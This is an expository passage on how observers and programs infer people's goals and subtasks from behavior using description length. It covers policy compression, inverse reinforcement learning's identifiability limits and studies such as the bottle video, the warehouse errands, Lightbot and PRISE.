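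The observer may also have seen too few of the person's tasks. Suppose someone divides the row of ten in the middle because they expect to make all 90 trips, but the observer sees only the trip from the second place to the ninth. Describing that trip takes seven bits without a division and 9.2 with one, because the subtask's policy takes four bits and no other observed trip reuses it. The observer therefore concludes that the person has no subtasks.

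After seeing a few more trips, the observer can make a different mistake. Suppose the observer also sees one trip from the second place to the eighth and another from the second to the tenth. Describing all three trips takes 21 bits with the row undivided, 19.5 with the cut in the middle, and 14.9 with a cut after the seventh place. The last description is the shortest because all three trips share their first six steps. The observer now infers a subtask but puts its end in the wrong place. To avoid this, the observer needs a sample that resembles the tasks the person had in mind.

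Even with the right tasks, the observer may use the wrong code. In the two-library model of melody learning, what counts as short depends on what a person has learned. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* makes the probability of using a program proportional to

*n*₁ + *a*₁*n*₂ + *a*₁*a*₂*H*

where *n*₁ counts its uses in the current melody, *n*₂ counts its uses across melodies, *H* is the probability of building it from scratch, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are weights. Suppose both weights are one and *H* is 1/1000. A program the learner has used four times in the current melody is then about 4,000 times as probable as an equally complex one they have never used, so its code is about 12 bits shorter. An observer who doesn't know what a person has learned can't tell which of the two the person would find shorter.

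A person's description of a melody can also change partway through. A learner who hears D, E, F, B might first store "go up three steps from D", which gets the last note wrong. If more Bs follow, the learner can revise this to a rise followed by a repeated B. But in the model, learners can revise only to a limited extent, so some may keep a description that an observer with the whole melody would reject.

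A preference for reuse can mislead the observer in a similar way. In one Lightbot puzzle, the more popular of two programs for the same actions had an extra instruction, so an observer who assumed that people wrote the shorter program would usually be wrong.

### What a compressed choice hides

In these examples, the demonstrator solves the task correctly. Policy compression adds another problem, because people who ignore part of the situation make systematic mistakes, which an observer can misread as preferences.

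Take the earlier case of three equally common pictures, where action 1 is right for two of them and action 2 is right for the odd one. A right choice is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The policy-compression rule implies that, for each picture,

ln [*π*(right) / *π*(wrong)] = *β* + ln [*P*(right) / *P*(wrong)]

where *π* is the probability of an action for that picture and *P* is its overall frequency. The first term on the right is the true advantage of the right action, multiplied by *β*. It is the same for all three pictures. The second term comes from the person's tendency to repeat frequent actions.

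Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2018), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice*, give a condition that determines these frequencies. For every action *a* that the person ever takes,

Σ *P*(*s*) e^(*βQ*(*s*, *a*)) / [Σ *P*(*b*) e^(*βQ*(*s*, *b*))] = 1

where the outer sum runs over pictures *s* and the inner one over actions *b*. For actions the person never takes, the left side is at most one. Let *k* = e^*β*, and let *q* be the frequency of action 2. The inner sum is then *k* − *q*(*k* − 1) for the two shared pictures and 1 + *q*(*k* − 1) for the odd one. The condition holds for both actions only if the first of these is twice the second, which gives

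*q* = (*k* − 2) / [3(*k* − 1)]

When *β* is 2, *q* is 0.281, which agrees with the frequency of 0.719 found earlier for action 1. The logarithm of 0.719/0.281 is 0.94, so the log ratio of right to wrong choices is 2 + 0.94 = 2.94 for the shared pictures and 2 − 0.94 = 1.06 for the odd one.

An observer who assumes a plain softmax rule leaves out the frequency term and mistakes 2.94 and 1.06 for the advantages, which are both 2. They would conclude that the person cares nearly three times as much about the shared pictures. Someone who wanted to help might then focus on pictures the person already gets right 95 percent of the time.

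| True advantage (*β*) | Frequency of action 2 | Softmax reading, shared pictures | Softmax reading, odd picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 2.82 | −0.82 |
| 2 | 28% | 2.94 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 32% | 3.77 | 2.23 |
| 5 | 33% | 5.70 | 4.30 |

If *β* is below about 1.32, the person gets the odd picture wrong more often than right, and the observer concludes that the person prefers the wrong action. With more capacity, the misreading becomes small relative to the true advantage.

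An observer who knows the compression rule can correct the error if the record of choices is representative. In the full record, action 1 makes up 72 percent of choices. Subtracting 0.94 from the first reading and adding it to the second gives 2 for both. An observer who saw only the odd picture would mistake the 74 percent of right answers there for the overall frequency of action 2, and correcting for that frequency would reduce the advantage to zero.

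Economists have studied similar choices under the name "rational inattention", in which people decide how much to learn about their options when learning takes effort. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matejka and McKay, 2015) showed that these people's choices depend on their prior beliefs as well as on what the options are worth. *Attentional Complements* points out that ignoring limits on attention can make substitute goods look like complements.

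The corrected figure of 2 still combines how much a right answer is worth to the person with how much capacity they have. A person who cares a lot but has little capacity can make the same choices as someone who cares less but has more capacity. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) finds that, when there are two options, separating value from capacity requires one observed characteristic that changes payoffs and another that changes the cost of information. In the picture task, these might be the size of the bonus and the time limit.

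At low capacity, no method, even one that uses the right model, can recover the person's preference for the odd picture from choices alone. If the person always takes action 1, the left side of Caplin and colleagues' condition for action 2 is (2/*k* + *k*)/3. This is at most one when *k* is between 1 and 2, so action 2 never appears if *β* is ln 2 (0.69) or less. The choices then show only that the advantage of action 2 is below ln 3, or about 1.1 on the same scale. The advantage could even be negative, since someone who prefers action 1 for every picture would make the same choices.

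### Why simplicity alone is not enough

Computer scientists call inferring goals from behavior inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that when an observer doesn't know how a person plans, the simplest combined account of the person's goals and planning is usually wrong. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't help.

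The observer has to explain the person's policy with a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each state, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. Three trivial explanations always work:

- The person values nothing, and their planner produces this policy whatever the reward.
- The person values exactly the actions they take and always chooses what they value most.
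- The person dislikes exactly the actions they take and always chooses what they value least.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Each trivial explanation needs only a program for the policy and a few extra instructions. Any other explanation must also contain enough information to generate the policy, so it can't be much shorter than a trivial one. Changing the sign of both the reward and the planner's response to it in an explanation gives another of about the same length, with the opposite goals.

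The person who always takes action 1 is a small example of the problem. The true explanation has to include both a preference for action 2 on the odd picture and a capacity too low to act on it. "Prefers action 1" and "takes action 1 out of habit" are both shorter explanations of the same behavior.

This result depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true explanation has the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their proofs to languages in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs. They also argue that a realistic explanation is longer than the trivial ones because it has to specify people's biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. That claim is a conjecture, but even without it, the observer can't rely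 on length to find the true explanation, because the trivial ones are already among the shortest.

A goal and a sensible planner are often much shorter than a list of everything a person does. But the shortest program for the policy may well calculate the actions from a goal too, and a planner that ignores its reward function can contain that entire program. Compression can therefore predict behavior well, and perhaps even find a structure close to the person's own, without identifying which part of it is the goal. Penalizing slow programs doesn't help either, because the planner that ignores its reward can run about as fast as the policy.

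Knowing a person's goal doesn't reveal their subtasks, since two cooks can divide the same dinner differently. Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that for any reward function and any policy, some planner would turn that reward function into that policy. Solway and colleagues' theory avoids this difficulty only by assuming a particular kind of planner, which takes shortest paths and always uses a subtask when one applies. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need an assumption of this kind. They argue that people must already share assumptions beyond simplicity, because people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes.

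### Modeling the demonstrator's limits

An observer can supply the missing assumption by considering only planners that fit what psychologists know about people. The correction for policy compression does this by assuming one choice rule with one unknown number. An observer can also check the assumption before using it. *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior* (2019) tests whether choices are consistent with rational inattention before estimating the person's values and information cost. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) recommends reporting a set of possible values instead of a single estimate, because any values that rank the options in the same order can explain the choices equally well.

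The observer can also infer how much a person thinks before acting. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives the example of someone who usually prefers an orange star to a blue one, but goes to the blue star when the path to the orange one is hard to find. A softmax rule can't explain this if the orange star is no farther away than before, because it depends only on how good each action is. A person who can search only a few steps ahead would behave this way without any change in preference.

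Jacob and colleagues infer both a person's goals and how many steps ahead the person searches. They tested the method on simulated travelers in a maze with five exits, who searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The method predicted 44 percent of the travelers' next moves, compared with 20 percent for a softmax model, and recovered the search depths almost perfectly. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to mistakes in inferring the value of each exit, so in this test search depth was easier to infer than goals.

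The method's advantage was much smaller with people than with the simulated travelers, who planned exactly as it assumed. In human chess games, the method predicted about 44.2 percent of moves, while a rival method that varied a different setting of the search predicted 43.6 to 43.8 percent. In a game where people described colors to a partner, the method did no better overall than a softmax model. The amounts of search it inferred still seem meaningful, because they were higher for stronger chess players and in games that gave players more time.

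People may also plan well but leave something out. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who plans using only some of the objects on the road. Including an object takes effort, so the driver tends to include those that improve the plan, but may also be biased toward noticing or ignoring certain kinds of object. If the driver leaves a patch of ice out of the plan and crosses it, someone using a standard method to infer the driver's preferences may conclude that the driver likes ice. Banerjee and colleagues fitted a standard model, which could include a reward for driving on ice, to 100 simulated trips by a driver who tended to ignore ice. The fitted model drove more erratically than the original driver and sometimes missed the destination.

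Banerjee and colleagues' method recovered simulated drivers' biases about ice and traffic cones well, but it was less accurate for parked cars. Hitting a parked car is so harmful that even a driver biased toward ignoring parked cars usually pays attention to them, and the bias therefore has little effect on behavior. The method also assumes that the observer knows what the driver wants, and they have not yet tested it on human driving decisions.

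How much behavior an observer needs to see depends on the task. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) score tasks by how much they should reduce an observer's uncertainty about how far ahead a person plans and how much they remember. In their task, simulated people pay to reveal rewards hidden in a branching tree, then choose a path through it. Some trees make different kinds of planner easy to tell apart, while others lead them to behave alike. No tree was best on every measure. An observer looking for subtasks could similarly choose maps where different decompositions predict different routes, as psychologists did with the subway ring.

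*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) is closer to inferring subtasks directly. It explains a demonstration with a computer program that can include subgoals and rules about their order, and evaluates each candidate program using a model of a planner with limited rationality. A longer program can therefore score higher than a shorter one if a person with realistic limits would be more likely to produce the observed behavior with it.

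### Timing and speech

The observer can also use evidence about how the person reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet with a strong hand. She may want to win money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him, and expect to lose because he seems confident. These opposite goals lead to the same action, but an observer who knew whether she was thinking about her cards or his behavior could tell which goal she has.

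Response times can provide some of this evidence. Lai and Gershman assume that a response takes longer when ln [*π*(*a*|*s*)/*P*(*a*)] is higher and when the person's choices in that state are more evenly spread. The second factor is the same for right and wrong responses to one picture, so only the first can make their times differ. In the three-picture case, the first factor is higher for a right response than for a wrong one by exactly *β* for every picture, so right responses should be slower by the same amount for the shared pictures and the odd one. An observer could then infer that the advantages are equal even though the error rates differ. This wouldn't work at the lowest capacities, where the person never takes action 2 and the observer therefore has no response times for it.

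Pauses might also break ties between decompositions. If someone walking from the left along the row of eleven places regularly hesitates at the sixth place, that supports a cut between the fifth and sixth places. Hesitating at the seventh supports a cut between the sixth and seventh. The observer would still have to rule out other reasons for a pause.

Speech can reveal preferences that never affect a person's choices. The person who always takes action 1 could say that action 2 is right for the odd picture. Programs can also combine words with actions. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) cites language-guided inverse planning as an example. But in Correa and colleagues' study, people's answers about their subgoals agreed only slightly better than chance with the routes they had taken, so what people say about their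 subtasks can't settle the question alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies to timing and speech if the observer treats them only as more behavior to compress. A planner that ignores its goals could reproduce a person's pauses and words as easily as their actions. To learn about subtasks from a pause, the observer has to assume that people slow down when they begin a new subtask. That assumption has to come from experiments on people rather than from a preference for short descriptions.

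## Tests in which people or programs infer subtasks from behavior

Researchers who test how well people and programs infer subtasks from behavior differ in what they count as a correct answer. Ideally, they would compare the inferred subtasks with those the demonstrator used, but most know only the structure they built into the task or how much observers agree with each other. An observer can do well on either measure and still be wrong about which subtasks the demonstrator used.

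### Dividing a video into actions

Buchsbaum, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring action structure and causal relationships in continuous sequences of human action*, tested whether people can find units in a video from repetition alone. They filmed 12 short motions with a bottle, such as shaking it or wiping its top, and combined them arbitrarily into four "actions" of three motions each. A 23-minute video showed each action 90 times, without pauses and never twice in a row.

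After watching the first video, 43 students watched ten minutes of a similar one and pressed a key whenever they thought a natural unit had ended. A third of the places between motions were true boundaries, so random presses would be right 33 percent of the time. The students' presses were right 50.2 percent of the time on average, and 21 of the 43 students did significantly better than chance. The students found 42.7 percent of the true boundaries, while pressing equally often at random would find about 29 percent.

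Observers did better as a group. When 36 other people watched the same video online, individuals were right 43.1 percent of the time. The researchers then kept only the places that unusually many people had marked, and 77.4 percent of these were true boundaries. Counting only people who had individually beaten chance raised this to 91.4 percent, but that figure is inflated because the researchers selected these people using the same answers they then scored.

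Buchsbaum and colleagues compared people with a statistical model that, like the Lightbot grammar, makes a unit more probable the more often it has occurred. With the settings they used in a later experiment, after 100 actions, a new three-motion action takes about 29 bits to describe, while one that has already occurred 25 times takes about two. Dividing the video at the true boundaries therefore gives a short description, and with suitable settings the model found every boundary.

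People could succeed at this by learning which motion follows which, so their success doesn't show that they compress the video. The next motion is certain within an action, and any of three motions can follow the end of an action. Someone who knows these associations needs about 570 bits to record the order of all 1,080 motions, the same as someone who has stored the four actions as units. Recording each motion separately would take about 3,870 bits.

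People also use the effects of actions to group motions, and a code for the motions alone leaves those effects out. In another experiment, Buchsbaum and colleagues added a sound after a run of three motions that straddled two of the repeated actions. People judged that this run went together about as well as the repeated actions did, and better than other runs that crossed a boundary. A version of the model without causes treated the sound as one more item in the sequence. It didn't explain these judgments, because it put the sound inside a unit instead of ending a unit there. The full model found the run because it assumes that people's actions tend to cause things, and that the effect comes when the action is complete.

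The researchers determined the correct answers in these experiments. They joined separate clips to make the three-motion units, so the person handling the bottle never planned those units. Buchsbaum and colleagues cite earlier studies of everyday videos in which observers agreed on the boundaries between actions, and these matched the actor's goals. Those studies come closer to testing real intentions, but knowing that someone meant to open a door doesn't reveal whether they planned the reach, the grasp and the turn as one unit or three.

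### Inferring errands from routes

A route can reveal subgoals even when no sequence of movements repeats, because an efficient person makes a detour only for a reason. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2015) used a simulated warehouse with nine items in three rows. Each job had a destination and one or two lists of items that a worker might have to bring there, with at most one item from each row. Workers could also pick up extra items if this added no steps, so passing an item didn't prove it was on the list.

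For each of 22 jobs, 29 people saw eight routes and inferred how many lists the job had and what was on them. The researchers' model makes the same inference by assuming that workers nearly always take the shortest route through the items on their list and that a job probably has few lists.

Stepping aside and back adds two moves, which is so improbable under the model's settings that describing the sidestep without a subgoal takes about 35 extra bits. Explaining it with a new list, used for only one of the eight routes, takes about 15 bits: nine for having another list and six for choosing one of the 63 possible lists. A single detour is enough to justify a new subgoal. Without a detour, evidence for a subgoal builds up slowly, as the worker keeps passing the same item when other routes would have been just as short.

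The model's predictions correlated at 0.973 with the share of people who chose each list. The correlation was 0.644 for a version that interpreted every route separately and 0.495 for a rule that listed all the items on each route. The comparison includes many lists that hardly anyone would consider, which makes a high correlation easier to get for all three models.

This correlation measures how closely the model agreed with human observers, not how often either was right. Nakahashi and colleagues describe jobs in which people identified the lists correctly, including one with two lists and no detours, but they don't report overall accuracy. The experimenters also wrote the lists, so there was no worker whose own subgoals could differ from the lists.

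In a second test, the researchers used the model to control a simulated helper that watched a simulated worker and fetched one of the items. After seeing only a few routes, the helper improved the worker's score almost as much as a helper that knew the lists. Here the inferred subgoals were useful as well as plausible. However, the simulated workers always planned optimally, which real workers would not do.

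### Goals with more than one part

A description of a goal must explain enough of the behavior as well as be short. Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires*, combined simple goals using "and", "or" and "then", such as wanting coffee and milk in either order and then a scone. They showed 33 people 19 pictures of a character's route to one or more of three places, on one day or two. For each picture, people rated from 0 to 10 how likely the character was to have each of three desires.

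The researchers compared two models that gave higher scores to desires with shorter descriptions. One of them also took into account how probable each desire made the route. That model had a correlation of 0.92 with people's ratings, compared with 0.80 for the model that used simplicity alone. The difference is statistically reliable but could be very small, since its 95 percent interval runs from 0.009 to 0.18.

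In one picture, the character goes to place A and then to place C. The desires "A and C" and "A then C" are equally simple, and both fit the route. But the route is half as probable under "A and C", because someone who wanted to visit both places in any order could just as well have gone to C first. People preferred "A then C", and more strongly when the character took the same route on a second day. In coding terms, "A and C" needs an extra bit each day to record which place came first. People's ratings therefore followed something like the full MDL sum instead of the length of the explanation alone.

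Velez-Ginorio and colleagues measured success only by how well the model matched observers' judgments. No real person had taken the routes. The three desires that people rated were the three the model ranked highest, so the experiment couldn't reveal an explanation that people would have found natural but the model had failed to produce.

### How a program finds subtasks by compression

The same problem arises when programs infer subtasks from recordings. Jiang and colleagues' method, LOVE, trains neural networks to do three things: determine at each moment whether the current subtask has ended, use the whole recording to select the next subtask from a fixed number of possibilities, and produce actions from the current state using a policy for each subtask.

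Once these parts work, the program can reproduce a recording from the names of its subtasks alone, because the policies fill in the actions and the stopping rule sets the boundaries. The length of the description is therefore the number of subtasks times the average bits per name, as in the formula at the beginning. Training minimizes this length while keeping the reproduction accurate. The program can shorten the description by using fewer subtasks per recording or by using the same ones more often.

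But the formula doesn't count the length of the subtasks' own policies. Suppose there are 64 recordings, each consisting of three subtasks chosen from the same four, with every possible sequence appearing once. Naming three subtasks takes 3 × 2 = 6 bits per recording. A program that stored every recording as one long subtask would need one name out of 64, which also takes six bits. If some sequences were more common than others, the long subtasks would give the shorter code. Yet they are a worse summary, because if each original subtask lasts ten steps, storing all four takes 40 steps and storing the 64 recordings takes 1,920.

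Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't minimize the length of the policies directly. They rely instead on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions, helped by a limit on the number of subtasks. They also require every subtask to last at least three steps during training, because the program otherwise tends to get stuck with single-step subtasks. These choices make the method practical, but they also mean that the subtasks it finds aren't simply the ones with the shortest total description.

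*When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (2024) gives a different justification for the same formula. It derives a measure of how much easier a set of subtasks could make learning, and shows that for a given number of subtasks, one way of optimizing this measure leads to the objective used in LOVE. This supports compression as a way to find subtasks that help a program learn, but it isn't evidence about which subtasks the demonstrator used.

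Jiang and colleagues judge their results mainly in the same way. They report that the subtasks helped programs learn new tasks faster and were more meaningful than those from earlier methods. *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* later modified the formula to account for the subtask already running, because continuing it takes fewer bits to encode than switching. This changes how many bits the code uses for boundaries, but even with a better code, the subtasks still need to be checked separately against the demonstrator's own.

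### Merging actions that often occur together

A simpler kind of program builds long units out of short ones. *PRISE* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) does this with recordings of robots handling objects. It first sorts the robot's continuous movements into a limited set of codes. Byte pair encoding, the procedure that divides text into tokens for language models, then repeatedly replaces the most frequent pair of neighboring codes with a new symbol.

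For example, in the cook's sequence from the beginning (wash, slice, slice, wash, slice, slice), "wash, slice" and "slice, slice" both occur twice. If the program merges "wash, slice" first, the most frequent pair becomes that unit followed by "slice". Merging this pair gives "wash, slice, slice" twice, which is the natural unit for preparing one tomato. Another merge would join the steps for both tomatoes into a single unit.

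The program therefore needs a rule for when to stop merging. In Buchsbaum and colleagues' bottle video, pairs of motions within an action occur 90 times, and pairs across a boundary occur only 30 times. Eight merges would recover the designers' four actions exactly. A ninth would join two actions that follow each other 30 times, and by the simple count of instructions it would still shorten the description by 28 symbols. An observer who kept merging as long as the count fell would end up with units larger than the designers' actions.

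Zheng and colleagues set the number of units in advance. They point out that too many merges can produce long units that fit the recordings but never occur in a new task. Their merging step also ignores the state, so the units it finds are closer to memorized chunks than to subtasks with their own policies. They report that robots learned new tasks better from a few demonstrations. They discuss recordings made by people operating robots remotely, so some of the demonstrators presumably had subtasks in mind, but they measured success by the robots' performance.

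Two more recent studies use no human demonstrations. In *Action Abstractions for Amortized Sampling*, Boussif, Ezzine and colleagues (2025) apply the same merging procedure to sequences that a program produces while learning. They keep the sequences with high rewards, add frequent runs to the program's available actions, and let it continue learning with the larger set. The program found good solutions faster, its sequences had shorter descriptions, and the new units reflected structure in the problem. These units come from the learner's own attempts, so there is no demonstrator to understand. In Harvey and colleagues' Minecraft study (2026), all the demonstrators were programs.

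### Recognizing a goal when the subtasks are known

An observer has an easier problem when given the possible subtasks. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) starts with a hand-written list of ways to divide each task into smaller ones. For example, making soup might consist of picking up an onion, chopping it and cooking. The observer has to work out which meal someone is preparing before they finish.

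Zhang and colleagues model behavior in three stages. A person first chooses how to divide the task, then puts the actions in a possible order, and finally carries out some of them while an observer watches. The first stage can favor divisions with fewer parts, and Zhang and colleagues cite Correa and colleagues' Lightbot study as evidence for this preference. However, their main experiment weighted all divisions equally, so it doesn't test whether the preference helps.

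The model also scores a goal by how many more steps the plan takes than that goal requires, which avoids the mistake of simply choosing the goal with the shortest plan. Suppose soup normally takes four steps and stew takes eight, and a cook's behavior fits either a roundabout six-step plan for soup or the usual plan for stew. The soup plan is shorter but includes two unnecessary steps. In a simplified version of the model, each unnecessary step divides the probability of the behavior by e, so the behavior is about 7.4 times as probable under stew as under soup.

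The researchers tested the method on kitchen tasks with more than 1,000 possible meals. The table shows how often it identified the right meal when given every action up to a certain point. The last column gives results for an earlier program that returns only one answer.

| Share of the plan seen | First choice correct | Correct meal among first three | Earlier program correct |
|---|---|---|---|
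| 20% | 10.5% | 19.8% | 6.0% |
| 40% | 44.0% | 71.8% | 32.6% |
| 60% | 75.5% | 97.4% | 80.9% |
| 80% | 80.3% | 96.3% | 91.5% |

The new method's first choice was better than the earlier program's early on and worse later. Zhang and colleagues emphasize the new method's top three answers, but comparing three guesses with one gives it an advantage. Its later weakness may come partly from the test data, because planning programs had produced the sequences by searching for optimal plans, and the earlier program is built on the assumption that people behave this way.

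People also do things unrelated to their goal. Zhang and colleagues inserted a single action, adding milk, into a sequence for making spaghetti carbonara. The earlier program inferred that the cook was also making vanilla pudding, because it had to fit every action into some task. Another stray action left it with no answer. Zhang and colleagues showed mathematically that an observer in the new framework can treat such an action as an unlikely extra and keep the original goal, but they had no suitable planning program to test this with. An observer using description length can make the same choice by spelling out the stray action separately when that takes fewer bits than adding a new task.

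These scores concern the final goal. The designers wrote all the subtasks in advance, so the method can choose among them but can't discover a division they left out.

### Checking the answer with the demonstrator

No published study appears to score compression-based inference against subtasks that the demonstrators reported. The Lightbot records could provide a first test, because they contain the robot's actions and the subroutines that people wrote. A researcher could hide the programs, compress the actions, and count how many of the inferred boundaries match those of the subroutines and how many subroutine boundaries were missed.

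The test would need to compare the method with simpler ones, such as marking a boundary wherever the robot switches on a light. Otherwise, a high score would be hard to interpret, since almost any method might find the most obvious units. The test should also check whether the method works for each player or only finds the most common way of dividing the puzzle. Combining many people's answers can give a much better match than most individuals achieve, as the bottle video showed.

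Asking people about their subtasks would extend the test to behavior outside programming, but the timing of the question could affect the answers. People asked beforehand may start planning in subtasks because of the question, and people asked afterward may describe a sensible division that they didn't use. Recording pauses or eye movements during the task could help researchers check the answers.

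### Demonstrations made to teach

Demonstrators can make their intentions easier to infer if they know someone is trying to learn from them. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compared people carrying out a task with people showing it to someone else. Participants moved around small grids with colored tiles, some of which lost them points. The paper's model of a teacher favors routes that would help an observer infer the rewards correctly, even if another route would be more efficient. People who were teaching changed their behavior as the model predicted, and a standard program for inferring goals learned more from their demonstrations.

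Teaching doesn't always take extra steps. In Nakahashi and colleagues' warehouse, a worker who had to collect only one item could choose a shortest route that passed no others, which would let an observer rule out several wrong lists. When every shortest route passed another item, the worker could take a longer one so that an observer wouldn't think that item was on the list.

Whether this helps a search for the shortest description depends on what the observer's code can represent. If the code includes goals and efficient planning, a detour can help, because the right subgoal explains steps that would otherwise take many bits to describe. But the observer also has to know that the person is teaching. Otherwise, when someone steps aside only to draw attention to an item, an observer who assumes ordinary efficient behavior would conclude that the person needed to go there.

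For a code that detects only repeated actions, the effect depends on whether the teacher is consistent. In the 18-step Lightbot route, the run Walk, Walk, Walk, Light occurs three times. If a teacher marks the start of every run by turning left and then right, which leaves the robot where it was, the route grows to 24 steps and takes about 65 bits to write out in full. Naming the longer run, including the two turns, reduces this to about 48 bits. The saving of 17 bits is more than twice the seven bits saved on the original route, so the gesture makes the subtask easier to find.

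Now suppose the teacher makes the gesture only once, in the middle of the first run, so that this run no longer matches the other two. Writing out the 20 steps takes about 54 bits, while naming the run that still occurs twice takes about 56, so an observer looking for the shortest description would no longer name that run, even though the teacher made the gesture to draw attention to what the robot was doing.
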